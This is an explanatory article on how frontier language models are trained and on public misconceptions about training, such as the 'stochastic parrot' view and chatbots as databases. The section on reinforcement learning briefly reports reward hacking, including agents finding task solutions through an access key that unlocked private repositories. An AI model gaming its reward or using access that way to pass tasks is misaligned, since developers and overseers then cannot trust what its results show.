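# Public misconceptions about how frontier language models are trained, and their effect on the debate about AI progress

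## How a frontier language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The model's choice of words depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Developers set the weights by training the model. They run it on examples, measure how badly it did, and change the weights slightly so that it would have done better. Frontier models are among the most capable current models, and developers put them through several kinds of training in sequence, over weeks or months.

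Arguments about how fast AI will progress often start from assumptions about how models are trained. People who think that training means absorbing the internet have a reason to expect progress to stop once all of it has been used. Others think that a chatbot looks up its answers, which gives them a reason to expect it to produce only what people have already written. Some of these assumptions were fairly accurate in 2020.

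A misconception about training is a belief about the process that conflicts with documented practice. A forecast is not in itself a misconception, because someone can understand every stage of training and still be wrong about how fast AI will progress. Most people who hold misconceptions are outsiders, meaning anyone who does not train large models, such as journalists, officials, investors and academics in other fields. Experts can hold them too. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that researchers have "folk theories", the informal explanations people use to make sense of a technology, alongside their technical knowledge.

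The companies with the strongest models publish little about how they train them. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies a release) describes training in a few short paragraphs, which list web pages from Anthropic's own crawler, public and private datasets, text generated by other models, cleaning and filtering, and then "post-training". More detail has to come from developers who publish everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full training process for models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models with their data, logs and code. The best closed models are stronger than these, and closed labs presumably have unpublished methods. The order and purpose of the training stages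 probably apply to closed models better than the exact quantities do.

### From web pages to a base model

Developers begin by collecting and filtering text. The K2 Team drew on large web crawls, Wikipedia, scientific papers, patents, court documents and programmers' forums. Software identified the language of each page, removed junk lines and personal information, and deleted duplicates across the whole collection. Three automatic classifiers then scored 7.75 billion web documents for quality, and the highest of the three scores determined each document's tier. The top tier held about 15% of the text, and the team built training sets from the upper tiers. At the Allen Institute, Ettinger and colleagues started with 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, tokens being the words or pieces of words that a model takes in and produces. From these they made a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, repeating some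 of the better material.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of predicting the next token. Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." After reading as far as "is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which for the larger K2-Horizon models has about 250,000 entries. The text itself supplies the correct answer. The penalty, or loss, at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

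loss = −ln(probability of the correct token)

If the model gave the correct word, "Paris", a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25 = 1.39. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, at 0.01 it is 4.61, and at 1 it is 0. Backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and the training program moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the program adjusted the weights after each batch of 33.5 million tokens. The run took 450,000 adjustments, or 15.1 trillion tokens. It had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model 40 times, usually after the loss had suddenly jumped.

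Researchers often quote perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If two tokens have losses of 1.39 and 0.69, their average loss is 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8.

"Pretraining loss" usually means this average on held-out text, which is text the model did not see in training. A lower loss is better, but only when the losses are measured on the same text. The K2 Team changed its data partway through the flagship's pretraining, and the training loss rose from 0.88 just before the switch to 1.10 just after it. The loss rose because the text was different, not because the model had become worse at language, and the team warns against comparing the two levels. The run ended at a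 loss of 0.98, which would be a perplexity of about 2.7 if the loss is in natural-log units.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has most of the finished system's knowledge but is awkward to use. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), a tutorial first written for engineers at Meta, compares a base model to a search engine's autocomplete box because it continues whatever text it gets and often fails to stop.

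### Counting the computation

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in such a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of training tokens. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and backpropagation requires about twice as many operations as the prediction. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI include an example with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the compute for this example as 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the result of the formula.

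Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The formula for estimating training computation should count only the parameters that are active for a given token. The K2-Horizon flagship has about 376 billion parameters in its main network but uses 23.6 billion per token, so pretraining it on 15.1 trillion tokens took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model in the same family with 32 billion parameters, all of them active, was trained on 21.9 trillion tokens, which took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The flagship therefore took half the computation to pretrain, despite having more than ten times as many parameters. Using its total parameter count in the formula would overestimate that computation sixteenfold.

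The rule also omits some of the extra work that very long texts require. It covers only passes in which the model learns from existing text, so reinforcement learning, where the model must first write the text it learns from, needs a separate count. Experiments before the final run must also be counted separately.

### Mid-training

Developers now usually add a stage between pretraining and the training that turns the model into an assistant. This stage barely appeared in public accounts a few years ago. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text: mathematics, code, long documents, worked reasoning, and records of models using tools step by step. Developers also use the stage to lengthen the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage and raised its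 flagship model's context window from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes mid-training as preparation for reinforcement learning that adds little new knowledge. Scores for the K2-Horizon flagship fit that account reasonably well. Between the end of the first mid-training stage and the end of the fourth, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 89.1 to 89.5. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 70.7 to 84.9, and its score on the 2026 papers of a mathematics competition rose from 81.3 to 92.5. The *Guide* also cites an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen models but failed on Meta's Llama. It attributes the difference to the reasoning-heavy text in Qwen's mid-training. According to the *Guide*, mid-training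 typically uses 100 to 500 billion tokens. Olmo 3 used 100 billion, and K2-Horizon, which came five months after the *Guide*, used far more than 500 billion.

A developer can also start here, with weights that someone else has trained. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, mostly on code, and perplexity fell steadily. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning.

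### Worked examples and human preferences

Everything after this point is called post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good answers. The loss is calculated as in pretraining, using −ln of the probability of each correct token, but only the tokens of the answer count, so the model reads the request without learning to produce it. The examples also teach the model the format of a conversation, in which markers show where each speaker begins and ends, so that it stops when its turn is over.

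The answers can also come from a model. A PyTorch tutorial from August 2025 describes a common method in which a model writes about ten answers to a question and a ranking system picks the best one for the training set. The tutorial puts the scale at a few billion tokens at most, but some projects a year later used far more. The K2-Horizon flagship was trained on 330 billion tokens of such examples.

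Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, such as tact or a readable style. People compare several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for this and other tasks. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a variant that needs less computation, has no separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues used it for Olmo 3.

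RLHF is the part of post-training that outsiders have most often heard of, but developers now leave it out for some purposes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, reports that work on reasoning and on agents (models that act through tools over many steps) often skips preference tuning entirely. According to *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the software company JetBrains chose not to use a reward model for its Mellum 2 model because a program could check every task in the set, and a reward model's errors might have obscured the training signal.

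### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

That alternative, reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, is the stage that least resembles the common picture of training. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a task as an instruction with a grader attached. They describe an environment as the set of actions the model can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, together with whatever those actions affect.

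The environment can be a copy of a software project with a known bug. *How models are made*, a set of 2026 lecture slides from UT Austin, gives an example from a coding benchmark that would work equally well for training. One test fails because of the bug, and 128 others pass. No person reads the code to judge a repair, which succeeds if the failing test now passes and the other 128 still pass.

One step of training on this task could go as follows. The model attempts the repair 16 times, the number that NVIDIA used in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Because the model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, the attempts differ. The tests run, and each attempt receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Say that four succeed. The training program now compares each attempt with its group, and in the method that *K2-Horizon* sets out the comparison is

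advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens the model wrote in the four successful attempts and lower the probability of those it wrote in the other twelve. It leaves out text that came from the environment, such as error messages. The slightly changed model then makes new attempts at other tasks.

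A successful attempt may contain a pointless detour, and this method reinforces the detour as much as the step that fixed the bug. The useful steps stand out only over very many attempts. If all 16 attempts fail, or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them; the K2 Team discards such groups. Tasks therefore have to be hard for the model, but not so hard that it almost never succeeds. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Mid-training matters so much here because training cannot reinforce an approach that the model never tries.

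Chess, PyTorch's example, shows the difference from imitation most clearly. A program that learns to copy Magnus Carlsen's moves is corrected at every move, but it cannot become better than he is. If the program is instead rewarded for winning, it gets only one piece of information per game and starts out much weaker, but it can end up stronger than Carlsen. Likewise, nobody shows the model a correct repair in the coding task, so it may pass the tests with one that no programmer has written.

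The grader then limits what training can achieve. If the model can obtain the reward without doing the task, training will strengthen that behaviour too, a problem known as reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. The K2 Team found that an access key it had placed in its training environments also unlocked its private repositories, where agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

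Mathematics and code came first because they are easy to check, but the range of tasks has widened. NVIDIA's list for Nemotron 3 Ultra includes office work, web search, science questions and safety. Some tasks are graded less strictly. For those that end in a document or spreadsheet, the K2 Team had another language model judge the files against written criteria. As far as outsiders can tell, closed laboratories also work this way on a large scale. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments for this kind of training in the following year.

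The order of these stages varies. Olmo 3's reasoning model was trained on worked examples, then on preference pairs, then by reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained five specialist copies of its flagship by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model, and trained that model on worked examples last. The stages also overlap. Nearly 17% of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus consists of solved problems with the reasoning written out, which a strict division would place in a later stage. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, thinks that many frontier models come from semi-isolated teams, each with its own part of the process, but doubts that the work really divides that way. Pretraining still takes most of the calendar time in some projects, though time doesn't measure how much each stage contributes to the finished model's ability. The first large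 Olmo 3 reasoning model took roughly 56 days, with about 47 spent on the base model, including mid-training, and 9 on post-training.

### After release

The developer eventually picks a final version of the weights and releases it. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Answering a user's question takes a great deal of computation, but it does not train the model. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so its information about June has to come from a source other than its training.

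Information can also reach a model through its context or from external storage, and Lin traces much of the confusion about what chatbots remember to mixing these up with the weights. The context is the conversation so far, plus any documents, search results or instructions that the product has given the model. It can be large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, takes in a million tokens, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). External storage consists of files, user profiles and saved notes that the company's software keeps outside the model and copies into the context when they seem relevant.

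If a user mentions a nut allergy while asking for recipes, that fact stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, and the model can use it. A new conversation the next day won't include it unless the product saved a note and inserts it again. If it does, the chatbot appears to have learned something about the user, though no weight has changed. According to the UT Austin slides, prompts and tools change "what the model does, never what it knows". That is true of the weights but too strong for the whole system, which can answer correctly from a document it has just received.

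A product includes more than its model, and several products can use the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model under two names. A company can also keep logs of conversations and use them as training data. This requires a further round of training, which produces a new set of weights for a later release.

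## 2018–2022: the picture of training as autocomplete on internet text

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. They were the first language models that many people outside the field heard of, and their training consisted only of pretraining. Users typed the start of a document and let the model continue it, so "autocomplete" was an accurate description.

"Internet text" was nearly right as well. OpenAI trained GPT-1, in 2018, entirely on books, according to *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). It trained GPT-2 on roughly 8 million web pages, according to *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (2020). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that each page had to be linked on the forum Reddit, and the link needed at least 3 points from other users. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced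 the model, 60% came from a filtered version of Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), 22% from an enlarged version of GPT-2's collection, 3% from Wikipedia and the rest from books. OpenAI gave extra weight to the text it thought better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the Common Crawl text.

This picture was going out of date by the time ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that 62.6% of the data for GPT-3.5, the family behind the first ChatGPT, was computer code, and only 27.3% was general web text. The estimate is inferred from the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens and whose vocabulary reflects the text it was fitted to. OpenAI may have used a different mix for the model itself. OpenAI had also begun training on human feedback, so most people first heard the autocomplete description applied to ChatGPT when it no longer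 fully fit.

### Parrot, JPEG and average

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. Most of the paper is about costs and harms: the energy and money that training takes, web collections too large to document, the dominant views those collections overrepresent, and the damage fluent text can do when nobody is answerable for it. The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a shorter argument about meaning. When people talk, they have intentions, and each keeps track of what the other knows. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model is trained only on the form of language, the strings of words, so it has no access to what they mean, and readers supply the coherence themselves. They describe the model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how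 probably they combine. They call this system a parrot, and "stochastic" means that chance plays a part in its choices.

That claim was mainly about what success on a test shows. Bender and colleagues thought that language models succeed only at "tasks that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", but did not say how many tasks that includes. They also expected developers to keep building larger models as long as size correlated with better performance.

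People later applied the phrase to all language models, including those trained by methods the paper did not discuss. Some take it to mean that a model is a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word by looking up what followed the last few words in other text. A commenter on the forum post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects that the paper made only the weaker claim that models with no training beyond pretraining just predict tokens from their context. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, complains that newspapers love to print the claim that AI only parrots or predicts the next word. She calls it "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are seldom literally false but mislead well-read people.

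The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the JPEG comparison in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). He starts with a Xerox photocopier that a German construction company used in 2013. The machine saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of an image once and reusing them. It made a sharp copy of a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but labelled all three 14.13. Chiang suggests thinking of ChatGPT as a copy of the web compressed to a hundredth of its size, from which a user can get the gist of a page but not its exact words. On this view, made-up facts are to be expected, because the program has to fill in what the compression discarded. He compares this to an image program replacing a lost pixel with the average of its neighbours.

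People who repeat Chiang's analogy seldom mention that he also said when to drop it. He said it would no longer apply once models produced output as good as their input, and that a company's willingness to train new models on that output would be a practical sign of this. Developers now routinely train on model output, though they select and check the text first.

The third description has no single author. Lin quotes it as "the average of the internet, edited for tone". Miller (2026), in *Humanity's Best Invention*, calls "average of all human expression" a common criticism and grants that it "isn't incorrect" at a technical level. An academic version turns what started as a complaint about bland prose into a theory of what models can do. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (Keon, Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why models write such generic advertising using regression to the mean, the statistician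 Francis Galton's idea that extreme cases tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

### From imitation to a ceiling

Together these descriptions suggest that a model's ability must level off near the human level, and probably below that of the best people. On this view, training teaches a model to imitate text that people wrote, and a model that imitates can only recombine or average that text.

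A university professor makes the argument with some care in a blog post, *What Quality of Language Will LLMs Converge On?* (2023). A text predictor looks for the most likely continuation rather than the best one. The professor imagines a chess program that always plays the move the community of players would be most likely to play. It would be well above average, because crowds are often wise, but probably no better than the best players. Writing, unlike chess, has no objective goal that a program can aim for. The professor concludes that any improvement in the models' writing "will only go in the direction of converging on the median", at least with the methods of the time.

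The press made this argument more briefly. In The Conversation's *ChatGPT and other language AIs are nothing without humans*, a sociologist writes that these models "can't reliably generate new knowledge, of course". *Beyond the Hype*, a post on a Springer Nature site that corrects ten myths about language models, rejects the idea that they are merely advanced autocomplete but still tells researchers that the models cannot formulate novel hypotheses.

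### What it takes to predict text

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, but the model can learn more than the surface of that text, for a reason Chiang's own essay gives. Suppose a file contains a million worked sums. The best way to compress it is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which can also do sums that were never in the file. Prediction works the same way. Few web pages contain "245 + 821", so the answer may not have been in the model's training data. If the model spreads its probability evenly over a thousand plausible numbers, its loss on the answer is −ln(1/1000), or about 6.9 (treating the answer as one token). If it can add, the loss is close to 0. Training therefore pushes the weights towards addition, even though nobody specified addition as a goal.

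Learning to predict text doesn't always teach a model the skills behind the text. Chiang reports that GPT-3 nearly always got arithmetic right with two-digit numbers but did so only 10% of the time with five-digit ones, apparently because it failed to carry the 1. He took this as a sign that the model had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic. That was a reasonable view of GPT-3, but the result was weak evidence about later models, which were trained more and in different ways.

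In an experiment known as Othello-GPT, researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. The model had learned something about the game that produced its training text. Nobody can yet work out from the training objective which abilities will appear this way, so *Against LLM Reductionism* advises caution about claims that a model can't do something. Scott Alexander goes further in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that people are predictors too, of their next sensation, and that this explains as little about human thought as next-token prediction explains about what happens inside a model.

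### Why a distribution is not an average

If half the writers in a collection spell a word "colour" and half "color", a well-trained model gives each spelling a probability of 0.5. It then writes one or the other. Chiang's pixel comparison fails here because two tokens can't be blended the way black and white can be blended into grey. The probabilities also depend on all the preceding text, so a model that has learned to continue both physics papers and forum quarrels predicts different words depending on how the page opens.

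A model that reproduces this distribution exactly still faces a limit. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model has perfectly learned the combined behaviour of several experts and draws its answers in those proportions, its expected score is the average of theirs, so it can't do better on average than the best of them. The proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to have answered each question. This is a precise version of the ceiling argument, and it is correct under those assumptions.

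Chatbots don't have to draw their answers in those proportions, however. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probabilities before the model chooses:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

Suppose three players each find the best move in a position half the time and otherwise blunder, each in a different way. Their combined distribution gives the best move a probability of 1/2 and each of the three blunders 1/6. At T = 1 the model plays the best move half the time, just as the players do. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales, which gives the best move 0.25 / (0.25 + 3 × 0.028), or 75%. Near T = 0 the model plays the best move almost every time, because the players' mistakes differ and no single blunder is as likely as the best move.

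Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models, with 50 million parameters, on game transcripts from the chess site Lichess. For each model, they kept only games by players below a chosen rating. The models saw the moves as text and were given no board or rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers attribute the difference to variety, since voting helps only when people make different mistakes. The professor's guess about the chess program was therefore right for the strongest of these groups and wrong for the two weaker ones. A model can surpass the players it imitates, but nothing in the experiment suggests that one trained on club players' games could reach the level of a world champion.

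Low temperature makes prose predictable because it favours the most likely words, even though writing often has no best choice. Lin blames bland output mostly on such product choices, along with training that favours safe phrasing and the standard instructions companies give their assistants. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, makes a similar point about ChatGPT's strong early tendency to write rhyming poetry. Researchers took it for an inherent limit of language models. Gwern thinks the more likely cause was the way the model splits words into tokens, combined with human-feedback training or the tastes of the people giving the feedback.

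### Pike's objection to "trained on the internet"

By 2024 some people who built software with language models had noticed that the old description was leading to bad forecasts. Pike (2024), in *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, quotes a forum comment that calls the models "Internet simulators" and a former head of software at Apple who said a model had "been trained on the entire internet". Pike agreed that this used to be true and was still mostly true, but he objected to the inference that models would always be bad at anything rare on the web.

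Pike listed some of the things that are scarce on the internet. People seldom write down their doubts about an answer they are giving, and few web pages show an experienced engineer reasoning about a huge old program. Models were also poor at making plans for agents and at following very long instructions. But a company that knows what is missing can pay for it. Pike cited reports that AI companies were already spending more than $1 billion a year with one supplier, Scale AI. Some of that money paid for labelling and rating existing text, and some for new material from academics, lawyers, accountants and poets. He imagined a set of 50,000 examples in which people with doctorates express thoughtful uncertainty about questions they can't answer. Microsoft had filled gaps in the training data of a small model, Phi-3, with text from larger models. Pike predicted that models would keep getting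 better at things that aren't on the internet but that people can demonstrate.

He was right about the direction, and early. But his argument still leaves a limit, because a model trained on an expert's paid demonstration is imitating the expert. Training on these demonstrations raises the limit from what people happen to have posted to what specialists can write down.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not use demonstrations. A reader called Erl made the general point in a July 2023 comment on the professor's post, writing that reinforcement learning can train a program towards any goal that someone can score efficiently. Erl added that ChatGPT already showed that models needn't stay at the median, since it had trained on a lot of Reddit but insulted people far less often than Reddit users do.

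### A test from mathematics

In 2026, language models settled several mathematical questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. They should not have been able to do this if imitation kept them near the human level.

On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points on a plane, the problem is to find how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2n. Erdős knew of arrangements that do slightly better than any fixed multiple of n, and he conjectured that none does much better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n grows. He offered $300 for the answer in 1982 and $500 from around 1995, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous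 Problem for 80 Years*.

The model found an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. Summarised Essays' *An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry* (2026) adds that the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10^100 points, but it keeps growing as a power of n, which the conjecture ruled out. Outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, verified the proof. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Gowers calls the result "a milestone in AI mathematics", and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto calls it the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself.

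OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for geometry. The result also counts against the "average" theory, because mathematicians had thought Erdős's bound was the best possible, and a system that repeated the prevailing view would have given the wrong answer.

By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The conjecture was that a polynomial map from a space to itself has a polynomial inverse if a particular determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, is a nonzero constant. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that anyone can verify it extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely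 to find it.

Even if such results recombine known techniques, as a believer in the ceiling could object, so do most human proofs. If recombination can settle an 80-year-old problem, it doesn't imply a limit near the human level. But these systems relied on much more than pretraining, so their results are weak evidence of how far a base model could get by imitation alone.

### The critics' remaining case

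The argument about meaning doesn't depend on a limit to what models can do. *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the metaphor by arguing that parrots can mimic speech without understanding words as people do, and that a model could prove any number of theorems without understanding them in that way. Developers now train models on the results of actions as well as on text, which weakens the premise that models learn from form alone. Informed people disagree about whether this gives models access to meaning. Bender and colleagues also proposed judging communicative intent by whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, which better scores can't establish.

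Their concern about fluency has also held up. They describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". As with the photocopier's floor plan, nothing in the translation showed that it was wrong. Better models make fewer such errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

The critics' best point about progress is that models' abilities are uneven. The professor's contrast between chess and writing fits the record fairly well, since the most striking results have come in subjects where someone can check an answer. Lin makes the related point that systems that search for new solutions work best with explicit criteria and less well when people dispute the criteria. Erl similarly suggested in 2023 that great writing might turn out like self-driving cars, which improved quickly and then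 stalled short of what people needed.

There is some evidence that writing has become more uniform. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports a University of Southern California study of scientific journals, local news and social media, which found that the variety of writing styles fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. The study measured what people published, so its results reflect how people use chatbots and how much they copy the chatbots' style. They don't show that models can't write any other way.

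Underwood, a literary scholar who uses computational methods, gives a more careful version of the ceiling view. He points out that the rapid progress of the past decade came from models that learned to imitate huge and varied collections of text and images, not from discovering some core of intelligence that made every particular skill possible. He therefore sees little reason to expect AI to vastly outperform people across a wide range of tasks. His view is compatible with everything that happened in mathematics in 2026, and it doesn't rest on a mistake about how training works. Whether it holds depends on how far gains in subjects where answers can be checked carry over to other subjects.

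## 2022–2026: what the public believes a chatbot does, and why

People who argue about parrots and averages at least agree that a language model predicts text. Most of the public pictures something else. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults how AI systems work, and then released the full dataset. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, calculated these shares from it:

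| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it responds to a prompt? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
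| | A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The margin of error is 3.2 percentage points. Most respondents (86%) correctly said that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text, but two thirds chose the database or the script as the way it works, so they believed that the answer already exists before anyone asks the question. Regular users answered almost the same as everyone else, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing word prediction, although frequent users did better on how AI learned to write. About half the sample knew that AI systems make things up, and users were no more likely to know it than non-users.

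The four shares for the second question add up to 100%, so no respondents were counted as not knowing. Someone with no opinion may have picked the database because much other software works that way. The 45% probably includes many people who found a database plausible but would not have described one unprompted.

The answers counted as correct are also incomplete. "It read huge amounts of text" describes only pretraining. The 23% who thought people had typed in answers were wrong about the main source of a model's knowledge, but developers do pay people to write answers to requests, and they train models on those answers. Word prediction describes how a model produces its output after every stage of training, but recent models also learn from their own attempts at tasks, with a reward when they succeed. Neither question had an option for this kind of training, so a respondent could get both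 right by knowing only how GPT-3 worked.

### A search engine that writes

For many people, beliefs about chatbots are close to beliefs about AI in general. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), about three in ten of 5,119 US adults named chatbots, or a particular chatbot brand, as the first technology that AI brings to mind. Only about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction. People also use chatbots for tasks they used to do with a search engine. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025), 68% of 239 American users said they had used language models to find facts quickly, "like a search engine".

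Interviews give a better idea of what people mean by looking something up. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students use Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students' most common belief was that Copilot ran a web search on their request and summarised the results. This is close to the truth, because Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software runs a search and copies what it finds into the model's context, and the model writes an answer from it. Some of the people who told Searchlight's pollsters about a database may also have been describing a product fairly accurately, even though they were wrong about the model it uses.

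The students carried over other beliefs from search engines. They widely agreed that Copilot chose its information by popularity, though some meant the top Google results and others the pages with the most clicks. Several suspected that advertisers could pay for a place in the answers. Many expected a repeated question to get the same answer unless the sources had changed. A database would work this way, but a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities can answer differently each time.

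The picture causes the most trouble with citations. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and took a link ending in .org.uk as a sign of reliability. The link led to a training course on talking to people in distress, which uses "sage and thyme" as a memory aid. The students generally felt reassured by citations and saw no need to open them. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation found the same habit in interviews with chatbot users in the United States and India. An Indian interviewee in its *Where Information Comes From* called chatbots "nothing but a library". Someone who thinks this way has little reason to check the answer against the source, because they don't expect a chatbot to change what the source says.

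Search makes chatbots more accurate. Lin cites a test on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, in which adding search results to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0%. But the model still generates both the answer and the footnote, and Seymour and colleagues point out that it can make the same kind of mistake in either.

Mishra suspects that the database belief leads people to trust chatbots too much. That is plausible, but none of these surveys tested it. For *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. The share who trusted chatbots' information at least somewhat ranged from 63% to 70% across public services, elections, climate change, health and law. Respondents trusted online search more on most topics, so they evidently distinguish between the two.

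### Why the weights can't be a database

A chatbot can also answer many questions with its search tool switched off, when the answers have to come from its weights. The weights are far too small to hold the training text, but this ability makes it natural to suppose that they do.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model can store. They trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on sequences of random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂(2,048) = 11 bits of information and each sequence carried 704 bits. Random tokens follow no grammar and report no facts, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored something about those particular sequences. The researchers then calculated how many bits someone would still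 need to write down the data exactly, with the trained model to help:

bits stored = bits in the data − bits still needed with the model's help

As a model was trained on more sequences, the number of bits it stored rose and then levelled off. The limit grew with the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

One of the paper's examples is a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the same limit holds for a model that large,

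capacity = 8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

capacity per token = 28.8 billion bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits

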